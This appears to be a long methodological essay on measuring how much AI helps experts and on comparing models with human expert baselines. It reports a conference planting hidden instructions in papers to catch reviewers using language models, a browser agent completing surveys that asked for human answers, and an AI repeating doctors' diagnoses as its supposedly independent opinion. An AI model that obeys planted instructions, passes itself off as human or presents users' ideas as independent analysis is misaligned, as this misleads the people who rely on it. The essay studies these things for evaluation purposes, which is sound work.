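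An expert can follow wrong AI advice without any change in score, as when a chemist replaces one wrong compound with a different wrong compound suggested by the AI. The evaluator should count these cases too, because three chemists who all adopt the same mistake from the AI will appear to have reached it independently.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Forty-three of them first answered each case using resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4 and could revise. The other 27 used the AI from the start. In the group that answered first, the average score rose from 75% before using the AI to 82% after.

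Everett and colleagues found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were only one point out of four, while 29 of the 52 gains were two points or more. The AI's analysis therefore helped much more than it hurt here, but a hospital would still want to know about the 8% of cases in which scores fell.

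The confidence ratings experts give before seeing the AI's predictions can show which experts benefit from them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. AI predictions did not improve their average performance, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. An evaluator who compared only average performance with and without AI would have concluded that the AI had no effect.

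Comparing confidence ratings from the two stages shows whether people know when the AI has helped them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once participants saw the AI's answer, but average confidence barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). Seeing an explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy. People who classified news articles in *The explanation makes sense* (2026) also became more confident with AI, whether or not it agreed with the reference labels. When the AI fully disagreed with the labels, the share of people's answers matching them fell from 26% to 18%. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't show that the AI helped, and the evaluator should check calibration again after the second stage.

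### How much of the gain is a second look?

Experts who return to a task may spot a mistake without any help. This is an old worry in radiology, where software has long marked suspicious spots on scans. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study of mammograms, radiologists always read first without the software and then with it. The study argued that the second look was not a major source of bias, since remembering an image need not make anyone more accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software, takes the problem more seriously. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its non-binding guidance for companies, warns that the effect of the software may be mixed up with the effect of the extra time.

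A control group can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. Suppose another 12 chemists interpret the same spectra and also start at 55%. After their answers are locked, they get the same extra time, internet access and invitation to reconsider, but no AI. They correct 9 wrong answers, change 3 right ones to wrong, and finish with 72 right, or 60%. The second look therefore accounts for 5 points of the first group's 17-point gain, and the AI for the other 12.

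Paying 12 more chemists to form a control group lets the evaluator estimate the effect of the AI itself, but less precisely than the overall gain. If every attempt is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 25 points for the 17-point gain and about 1 to 22 for the 12-point effect of the AI. The second interval is wider because the control group's improvement is uncertain too. Both real intervals would be wider than these, since the same chemists and spectra appear repeatedly.

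Everett and colleagues had no control group that took a second look at its answers without AI. But the doctors in their other group, who had AI from the start and wrote their answers only once, scored 85%. They also spent slightly less time per case than the doctors who answered first and then revised with AI (631 seconds against 688, a difference that chance could explain). A second look therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain from AI, though it could explain part of the revising doctors' rise from 75% to 82%.

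### A gap between sessions, or separate groups?

The FDA's guidance describes two ways to compare radiologists with and without software. In the staged design, which it calls "sequential", the radiologist reads a scan alone and then immediately reads it again with the software's marks. In a crossover, the radiologist reads half the scans alone and half with the software, then swaps the conditions at least four weeks later. The swap cancels out any effect of the session itself, such as tiredness on one of the days.

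The FDA matches the study design to how people will use the software, with a sequential design if they consult it after their own reading and a crossover design if they have it open throughout. The same reasoning applies to scientists. If a laboratory's chemists keep an AI chat open from the moment they see a spectrum, a sequential design doesn't reflect how they work.

The evaluator can also randomly assign different experts to work with or without AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did this with physicians, balancing the groups by career stage. No physician saw the same case twice, so none could remember it or stick to an earlier answer. They found no significant improvement from access to the AI.

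| | Staged | Crossover with a gap | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | Highest | In between | Lowest |
| Memory of the task | Complete | Fades if the gap is long enough | None |
| Practice and fatigue | Fall on the stage with AI | Balanced by varying the order | Similar in both groups |
| Anchoring on one's own first answer | Strong | Weak if the memory has faded | None |
| Corrected and spoiled answers | Counted directly | Mixed up with ordinary inconsistency | Invisible |

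Staged designs have more power because a strong expert tends to score well both times, so most of the variation between people cancels out. If scores vary equally in both conditions, the variance of one expert's gain is

2σ²(1 − r),

where σ² is the variance of scores between experts and r is the correlation between their scores with and without AI.

Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, give real values for r. In the larger of their two studies, 19 readers looked for polyps in colon scans from 100 patients, and the researchers measured unaided performance in both a sequential and a crossover design. The value of r was 0.95 in the sequential design and 0.83 in the crossover, which gives variances of 0.10σ² and 0.34σ². With different people in each condition, r is zero and the variance is 2σ². Counting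 only differences between readers, each separate group would need about 20 times as many people as the sequential design to be equally precise, or 6 times as many as the crossover.

The two designs gave similar estimates of how much the software helped. The area under the ROC curve for finding polyps in a section of colon rose by 0.015 in the sequential design (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.024) and by 0.021 in the crossover design (0.004 to 0.039). Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the sequential design can save time and money. That seems right for this kind of software, though the evidence about diagnosis is less favourable.

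Whether experts forget a case between sessions depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions, at least two weeks apart. The radiologists' judgements moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not towards a prediction they had seen in an earlier session. This is good evidence that two weeks was long enough for chest X-rays. A chemist who has learned the name of an unusual compound, and why the spectrum fits it, might remember both for much longer.

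Some participants also drop out during the gap between sessions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants did not come back after 28 days. At that rate, the invented study would lose 3 of its 12 chemists. Agarwal and colleagues needed a partner that could guarantee participation in repeated sessions over several months, and found one in a Vietnamese healthcare system.

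A crossover can't give a reliable count of the answers AI corrected or spoiled either, because experts are inconsistent even without AI. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists judged 50 breast ultrasound cases twice without AI, four weeks apart. The rank correlation between each radiologist's two sets of judgements was only 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order both times. A chemist who names a different compound a month later with AI might therefore have changed the answer anyway.

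Using different tasks in each condition prevents participants from remembering their earlier answers and removes the need for a gap between conditions. Each participant in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) did one programming task with AI and another without. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and which task went with which, so that neither practice nor a harder task would favour one condition. This is a good, inexpensive way to estimate average uplift, but it can't show which answers the AI changed because nobody does the same task both ways.

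Evaluators can also compare two AI systems by repeating the staged design after a gap. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then with one version of the software. A month later they did the same with the other version. The study compared each aided reading with the unaided one from the same session. It did not control for repeated exposure, although each radiologist read every X-ray four times.

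### Does it matter who answers first?

Experts who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own judgements. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements. They revised only about 5% of the judgements that disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate (94% against 90%).

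Answering first also protected them from bad advice. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree most, and so trusted the ground truth most, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's prediction came first | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the radiologist answered first | 94% | 66% |

The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. Having the radiologist answer first would have looked better with a weaker AI and worse with a stronger one.

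Barinov and colleagues found a larger difference. Three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases alone and then with AI. Four weeks later, they judged most of the cases again with the AI visible from the start. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.75 alone, 0.78 when they saw the AI after judging alone, and 0.82 when they saw it from the start. This evidence is weak because only three radiologists took part, they all did the sessions in the same order, and some of the researchers worked for the AI's vendor.

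Barinov and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why their result differs from earlier ones. People searching for polyps can add the software's marks to their own, so the order hardly matters. But accepting the AI's advice on whether a lump is malignant can mean admitting they were wrong. Naming a compound from its spectrum is more like judging a lump than searching for polyps.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The 17-point gain in the invented study could therefore be too high or too low. The second look inflates it, while the chemists' attachment to their first answers may hide part of what they would gain by using AI from the start, and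 there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

The AI can become anchored too. The system in the trial had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where it had those answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers. The AI was apparently repeating some of the doctors' own ideas as a second opinion.

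This finding comes from a version of GPT-4 used around the start of 2025, and newer models may behave differently. An evaluator can avoid the problem by having the software send the AI only the spectrum and record the AI's suggestion before the chemist starts a conversation. If the purpose is to study how chemists use AI in practice, the chemists should be free to mention their own guess, but the evaluator still needs the independent suggestion for the table of corrected and spoiled answers.

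### Can the first answers serve as an unaided baseline?

The two scores accurately show how much AI helps only if the experts try as hard in the first stage as they would if there were no second. The FDA warns that radiologists may put less effort into the unaided reading, which makes the software look more useful. A chemist who knows she can use AI in ten minutes has little reason to work through a tedious set of peaks by hand. If this lowered the chemists' first score in the invented example from 55% to 50%, the apparent gain from the second stage would grow from 17 points to 22, and the model's lead over unaided chemists would grow from 10 points to 15.

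The available evidence suggests that experts don't try much less hard on their first answers because they know AI will follow. In the studies by Obuchowski and colleagues, radiologists working alone did slightly better when they knew the software would follow than in the separate unaided sessions of the crossover. The first answers in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75%. This was almost the same as the median of 74% in the trial by Goh and colleagues for physicians who worked without AI and didn't expect to get it later. Both trials used the same cases and marking scheme, but they had different doctors and graders. Experts also have less opportunity to slack off on a short case under observation than on a long task at home.

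As a remedy, the FDA suggests that the evaluator randomly pick some cases for each reader that will end after the unaided reading, and reveal which ones only once that reading is complete. Readers then can't count on getting help, and a separate draw for each reader ensures that someone reads every case with the software.

The invented study could use the same method to provide the second-look control. After a chemist locks an answer, the software would give access to the AI on a random half of the tasks and only extra time on the other half. Each chemist would serve as their own control, so the study would not need 12 more people. But with only 60 attempts in each condition, the interval for the AI's 12-point effect would run from about −3 to 26 points, so the study would need more spectra per chemist to show that the AI helped at all.

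If the evaluator pays a bonus only for final answers, a chemist loses no money by leaving the first answer half done. Paying for accuracy at both stages fixes this. The evaluator can also check for rushed first answers by comparing the time spent on them with the time taken by a few chemists who never get AI.

Seeing AI explanations can also improve experts' later first answers. By the tenth spectrum, a chemist who has read nine explanations may have learned a new method from them, so the first answer is no longer really unaided. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by having radiologists assess all 50 patients without AI before seeing any AI predictions. The invented chemists could likewise do all ten spectra without AI before returning to them with it. They might forget some of their reasoning in between, so the form should show them their earlier notes.

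An evaluator who can't take these precautions can still use the first answers to see what AI changed. The score for chemists without AI should then come from a separate group who know they won't get to use AI.

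## Can a ban on AI be enforced, and whom does it exclude?

Banning AI gives a sound unaided score for chemists only if participants follow the rule and chemists who refuse to work without AI would score about the same as those who agree. Neither condition is safe to assume now that many scientists use AI every day.

Some people break a ban on AI on purpose, for example by photographing a spectrum and sending it to a chatbot. People can also break it without noticing, because a search for a peak position may show an AI summary above the results, and a text editor may finish the sentence that explains the answer. Analysis software is harder to classify. A program that predicts the spectrum of a candidate compound may use machine learning without being generative AI, while the help panel in the same program may be a chatbot.

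### What "internet only" has to spell out

Listing "internet access" among the participants' resources, one of the examples McCaslin and colleagues give, leaves all these cases open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is much more specific. For eight weeks, 153 novices tried to carry out laboratory steps that model the making of a virus, and 76 of them had the internet but no AI. This group could use search engines, databases, preprints and online textbooks. They could read forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging because another person might have helped.

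A similar list for the invented chemists might look like this:

| Tool | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Allowed, with AI summaries blocked | The summary may name the compound |
| Journals, textbooks, databases of spectra | Allowed | Chemists normally use them |
| Software that displays and processes spectra | Allowed in a named version, with any AI assistant off | An update could add an assistant |
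| Software that predicts a spectrum from a structure | Allowed, and named in the report | It isn't generative AI, but it may affect the score |
| Spell checker | Allowed if it only corrects spelling | Some writing tools also suggest content |
| Chatbots and AI literature tools | Banned | They are what the rule is about |
| Forums | Reading only | Someone could answer a posted question |
| Personal phone | Stays outside the room | It gives access to everything above |

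Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, blocked known AI tools on both the devices and the network, and logged what people used. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people barred from using AI reported occasional use, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If everyone answered honestly, the group used AI in about 1% of its sessions at most, and excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. The ban was weakest between sessions, when participants had their own devices and the only safeguard was a rule against using them for the study.

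### What a few rule-breakers do to the score

Suppose that 3 of the 12 invented chemists secretly use AI and score 72%, while the other nine score 55%. The "unaided" baseline becomes

(3 × 72% + 9 × 55%) / 12 = 59%.

The model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. An uplift study that used these chemists as its control group would find 13 points instead of 17. In general, if a share c of the control group has the same help as the aided group,

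measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c).

An evaluator who knew c could recover the true figure by dividing by 1 − c, but c is usually hard to find out because people who cheat tend to hide it.

Both errors make the model look less capable than it is, so a safety assessment could understate its risk. The errors also grow as AI improves. If the three chemists had copied answers from a newer model and scored 80%, the baseline would reach 61%, even though no participant knew any more chemistry.

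### How common is undeclared use?

The early estimates of AI use are for crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had a language model write a summary for them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates the rate of use at about 30%. The rate fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

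In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected respondents of using AI if they copied questions and pasted in outside text, or if they admitted to using it. On Prolific, 8% of 50 respondents were suspected, compared with 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The recruitment site seems to matter a great deal, though Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

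The best evidence about experts comes from peer review. ICML, a machine-learning conference, let some of its 2026 reviewers use language models and banned others from using them. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said that either rule was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model to put two particular phrases in its review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban, with 795 reviews between them.

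That was about 1% of all reviews, but the total apparently includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate under the ban was higher. The trap also mostly catches people who give a model the PDF and paste in its output, and it was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, so the true number of violations was probably well above 795. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and a paid chemist in a short session may have less reason to cheat. Still, an expert's agreement to a ban, even when voluntary, is not enough evidence of compliance.

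### Developers who would not work without AI

Stricter enforcement does not help with people who openly refuse the ban. METR had this problem in its studies of software developers, as described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took longer with AI than without it. A second study began that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks.

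The developers worked on their own projects. They described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
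| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR also thinks the later estimates are too low, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from the data. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

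Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the other six, so it would save 32 of the 100 hours. If the developer holds those four back from the study, the study will find that AI saves no time.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR disallowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The finished code could also differ with and without AI, for instance in its testing or documentation. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. That is reasonable given the missing people and tasks, but the timing and quality problems could make the estimate too high or too low. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence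 of how much.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR attributes them mostly to higher expectations of AI, but some developers who refused to work a day without AI for $50 an hour might have accepted for $150.

### Would scientists refuse too?

Participants holding back tasks is less of a concern in most human expert baselines, because the evaluator usually assigns the tasks. A ban also burdens baseline participants less. METR's developers had to do their own work more slowly, without AI, while a chemist in a study gives up a fixed number of hours and is paid for them.

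Scientists may also depend on AI for different tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A chemist who uses ChatGPT this way might be happy to interpret a spectrum by hand but object to searching the literature without AI. This is a guess, because message counts don't measure how much someone would mind losing the tool.

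Refusing to take part at all is a problem in any field. Suppose that three of the invented chemists rely heavily on AI and would get 14 of their 30 attempts right without it and 25 with it. The other nine would get 52 of 90 right without AI and 61 with it. Together, the twelve chemists score the usual 55% without AI and 72% with it. If the three heavy users decline to take part, the unaided baseline rises to 58% and the uplift from AI falls from 17 points to 10.

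A ban on AI could just as easily lower the baseline, since the heavy users it excludes may be the most skilled chemists, who took up AI early because they like new methods. An evaluator should therefore ask everyone who declines to take part why they declined and how often they use AI, and report how many refused because of the ban.

### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
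|---|---|---|
| Supervised session | Staff time and travel, and busy experts may decline | Help obtained before the session or during a break |
| Locked study computer | Setting it up, and experts lose their usual software | A second device |
| Screen recording | Privacy, and hours of checking | A phone beside the screen |
| Keystroke and browsing logs | Privacy, and someone must decide what looks suspicious | A short answer typed by hand |
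| Asking people whether they used AI | Almost nothing | People who lie or didn't notice |
| Hidden instructions in the task files | A little preparation | Photographs, retyped questions, and models that ignore the instructions |
| AI-text detector | Little money, but false accusations | Short or edited answers |
| Higher pay | Money | People who won't give up AI at any price, and secret use |
| Fixed tasks | The work is less like the expert's own | People who refuse to take part |

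Simple ways of enforcing a ban work poorly on their own. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from 4 in 50 to none, which could be chance. All 150 of their Prolific participants denied using AI, including those who copied and pasted suspiciously. With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants were still suspected of using AI, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

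Xu and Malkin also cite several studies in which AI-text detectors were unreliable, even on longer texts. Detectors are useless for the invented study, where the answer is the name of a compound. Logs are also weak there, because they work best when someone pastes in a paragraph, and a chemist can read a name on a phone and type it in seconds. Speed does not identify AI users either. The suspected AI users took longer over the survey than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference could be due to chance.

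Browser agents, which can operate a browser by themselves, are a newer problem. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's agent filled in surveys without producing any of the usual typing or pasting signals. But when a survey called for human answers, it refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. The agents also nearly always identified themselves as AI when asked directly. A written ban and a direct question about being AI are therefore worth including, though later agents may behave differently.

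Evaluators also have to decide what to do with participants they suspect of using AI. Suppose monitoring catches two of the three secret AI users in the invented study and wrongly flags one honest chemist. Dropping all three flagged participants lowers the baseline from 59% to 57%, closer to the true 55%. But if the honest chemist was flagged for answering unusually fast, the evaluator may have excluded one of the best chemists in the sample. It is safer to talk to suspects before excluding them and to report the score both with and without them.

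For a study this small, I would choose supervised sessions on study computers, with phones left outside the room. At 20 minutes per spectrum, the 120 attempts take 40 hours, so paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would add $4,000, a modest amount if it brings in chemists who would otherwise refuse. The extra money should go toward the hourly rate, because a bonus for right answers would also reward secret AI use. For a task that takes weeks, supervision would cost far more, and the evaluator might have to accept logs and spot checks instead.

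METR plans to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and to use fixed tasks. It also considered having each developer use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

Another option is to drop the ban and compare two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design doesn't exclude people who refuse to work without AI. The result can help a laboratory decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show how either model compares with no AI.

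Surveys also avoid the need for a ban. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and its earlier research found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

### Do people used to AI still show their unaided skill?

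Even a chemist who follows the ban may do worse than usual on the first day without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to members of the public, some of whom had an AI assistant. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the AI solved 57% of those problems, against 74% for people who never had it.

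The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated that gap. A second experiment with 585 people fixed the problem, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Since people chose how to use the AI, this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

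The participants had no financial reason to try hard, and they had used the AI for only a few minutes. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a chemist who has used AI for two years. But they suggest that evaluators should announce the ban in advance and should not schedule an unaided session straight after an aided one.

Evaluators can also check whether participants are just out of practice. Suppose each invented chemist does the ten spectra in random order, and the group gets 27 of the first 60 attempts right (45%) and 39 of the last 60 (65%). The average is still 55%, but the chemists match the model in the second half. The first figure is more useful to a laboratory that wants to know what would happen if its AI service failed tomorrow, while a safety assessor asking whether a model can substitute for human expertise should use the second, because an afternoon of practice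 was enough to restore the skill.

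## Which human score should the model be compared with, and how certain is it?

The evaluator has to turn the chemists' 120 attempts into one figure to compare with the model's 65%. Most evaluators use the average, but other choices are reasonable and can reverse the result. Suppose the 12 invented chemists got 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 3, 3 and 1 of their ten spectra right, for the usual total of 66.

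| Human score | Invented result | The model's 65% is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all attempts | 55% | 10 points ahead |
| Median chemist | 60% | 5 points ahead |
| 75th percentile of chemists | 70% | 5 points behind |
| Highest-scoring chemist | 80% | 15 points behind |
| Spectra that at least one of three chemists got right | 75% | 10 points behind |

The mean score suits a laboratory that gives each sample to whichever chemist is free. The chemist who got only one spectrum right pulls the mean down but hardly affects the median. Before switching to the median, the evaluator should find out why that chemist scored so low. If the chemist came from the wrong specialty or gave up early, the study has a problem with recruitment or pay, and the median would hide it.

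A claim about leading experts should rest on a comparison with a high percentile or the top score. However, the top score overstates the chemist's ability, because luck has a large effect on a score from ten spectra. If two attempts by the same chemist have a correlation of 0.1, about half the variation between the chemists' scores is luck. The two who scored 80% would then probably get about 68% on new spectra, only slightly more than the model.

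### Why don't three chemists reach 91%?

The last row of the table counts a spectrum as solved if any of its three chemists named the right compound. (For work with graded scores, the equivalent is keeping the best attempt at each task, as *TasteVal* did.) If every attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one of the three chemists would succeed on 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, of the spectra.

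Real attempts aren't independent, because some spectra are hard for everyone. Overlapping peaks confuse all three chemists, who may also have learned the same rules of thumb and searched the same databases. The invented chemists' results could look like this:

| Chemists who got the spectrum right | Spectra, if attempts were independent | Spectra in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | 14 |
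| Two | 16 | 8 |
| One | 13 | 8 |
| None | 4 | 10 |

Both columns average 55%, but in the invented study at least one chemist succeeds on only 30 of the 40 spectra, or 75%. Even that overstates what three chemists could achieve together, because someone would have to pick the right answer when they disagreed. A panel that reported the compound named by at least two members would be right on 22 spectra, or 55%.

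A score of this kind also rises as more experts attempt each task, even if the added experts are no more skilled. The evaluator should therefore state how many experts attempted each task and give the model the same number of tries. The invented model solves 31 spectra with three tries, one more than the chemists, but trails them by 10 points with one try.

### Questions that five experts could not answer

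Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) sorts the benchmark's 99 questions by whether any expert solved them. One example is which gene researchers had switched off in a set of samples. The answers come from known properties of the data or from separate laboratory tests, so a question can have a reliable answer even if no expert can find it. Up to five experts attempted each question, and at least one succeeded on 76, which Anthropic calls human-solvable. Nobody solved the other 23, which remained after Anthropic removed four broken questions.

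The panel's score is therefore 76 out of 99, or 77%. Anthropic doesn't give an average for individual experts. If exactly five experts tried every question, the same panel score could come from an individual average of anywhere from 15% (one success per solved question) to 77% (every expert solving all 76).

This makes it hard to judge Anthropic's statement that current models "perform on par with human experts". The best model in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 82.6% on the human-solvable questions and 29.6% on the rest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. That works out to about 70% on the whole set on a single try, which is below the panel's score but may well be above the average expert's.

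Models have since improved. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 91.4% on the human-solvable questions and 51.8% on the others. If the two groups still contain 76 and 23 questions, its overall score is about 82%. A model that answers once now does slightly better than a panel that gets credit for any success among up to five attempts. The margin is small, and scores can change between system cards. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.9% on the human-solvable questions in Anthropic's June card and 90.1% in September, although the later test put tighter limits on software and websites.

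Anthropic also states in its April post that Claude "outperforms panels of five domain experts" on some of the 23 unsolved questions. The panel scored zero on these questions because Anthropic selected the ones it had failed. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of solving a certain kind of question. All five will fail on about a third of such questions, which will then be counted as unsolved. A new expert from the same pool would still solve 20% of them, and a new panel of five would solve 67%, so the new panel would appear to outperform the first even though it was no better.

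The same selection effect could favour the experts. Opus 5 fails about 9% of the time on questions that at least one person solved. If an evaluator kept only those that the model always failed, the experts would easily outscore it.

Giving the 23 questions to a new panel would show how much of the model's apparent advantage comes from how the questions were selected. The result is still informative, because the model correctly answered questions that several specialists had failed. If a laboratory's own experts are stuck on a similar question, asking a model is worthwhile as long as the laboratory can check the answer.

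Checking matters because many of these successes are hard to repeat. The models attempted every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the questions it solved at least once in the unsolved set, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. These percentages and its average of 23.5% are consistent with it solving nine of that set's 23 questions at least once, including four that it solved at least four times. Counting a question as solved after any one success, as Anthropic did for the experts, would therefore raise its score on the set from 23.5% to 39%.

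### Fifty-seven people since 2018

With a larger group of experts, an evaluator can say roughly where a model would rank among them. Anthropic does this with the RNA design task mentioned in the first section, which comes from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants get RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but aren't told what the score means. They predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones to score as high as possible.

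Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic also calls them "candidates", so this may have been a hiring test, which would have given them a good reason to try hard.

Anthropic compares the model's average over eight attempts with two thresholds, the 75th percentile of participants and the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market.

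A percentile estimated from 57 people is not very precise. The 90th percentile falls between the fifth- and sixth-best scores. If the participants were a random sample of that job market, the market's true 90th percentile could plausibly lie between the second-best and eleventh-best scores. They probably were not a random sample, which adds uncertainty.

The top score is even less stable, because it tends to rise as more people take the test. If Dyno tested 200 more people like the first 57, there would be a 78% chance that one of the new people had the best score overall. Mythos 5.1's one winning attempt was also the best of eight, so it is weaker evidence than an average above the top person's score would be.

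The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Anthropic reported in July that one attempt by Opus 5 had beaten the best person at predicting the scores of the top sequences. But Anthropic only recently started reporting that measure, and the participants were scored on all sequences. They might have built different models if they had known about the new measure. Anthropic sensibly applies its thresholds only to the original measures.

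A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't specify, in its descriptions of the task, which AI tools participants could use. Someone who took the test in 2018 had nothing like a modern coding assistant, while a recent participant could have used one to write most of the code. If recent participants did use AI, some of the highest human scores may partly reflect the work of earlier models. Even if nobody did, the results span eight years of progress in ordinary machine-learning software.

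Dyno could resolve much of this by publishing the year and the permitted tools for each score. Separate percentiles for people tested before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would also help, although they would be even less precise. In a group of 28, the 90th percentile depends on roughly the top three scores.

### How uncertain is the 55%?

The standard error is the typical gap between a study's score and the score that a much larger study of the same kind would find. For a share p of n independent attempts, it is

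√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/120) = 4.5 percentage points.

But the 120 invented attempts come from only 12 people, and a strong chemist tends to be right more often than a weak one. If each person makes m attempts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard error has to be multiplied by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, this is √1.9, or 1.38, so the standard error rises to 6.3 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 43% to 67%, which contains the model's 65%. (With so few chemists, a multiplier of 2.2 would be more accurate and would give 41% to 69%.)

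The spectra add more uncertainty if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about spectra in general and not just these 40. Three chemists attempted each one, and in the invented results two attempts at the same spectrum have a correlation of about 0.46. Including this changes the multiplier to

√(1 + 9 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.46) = 1.68.

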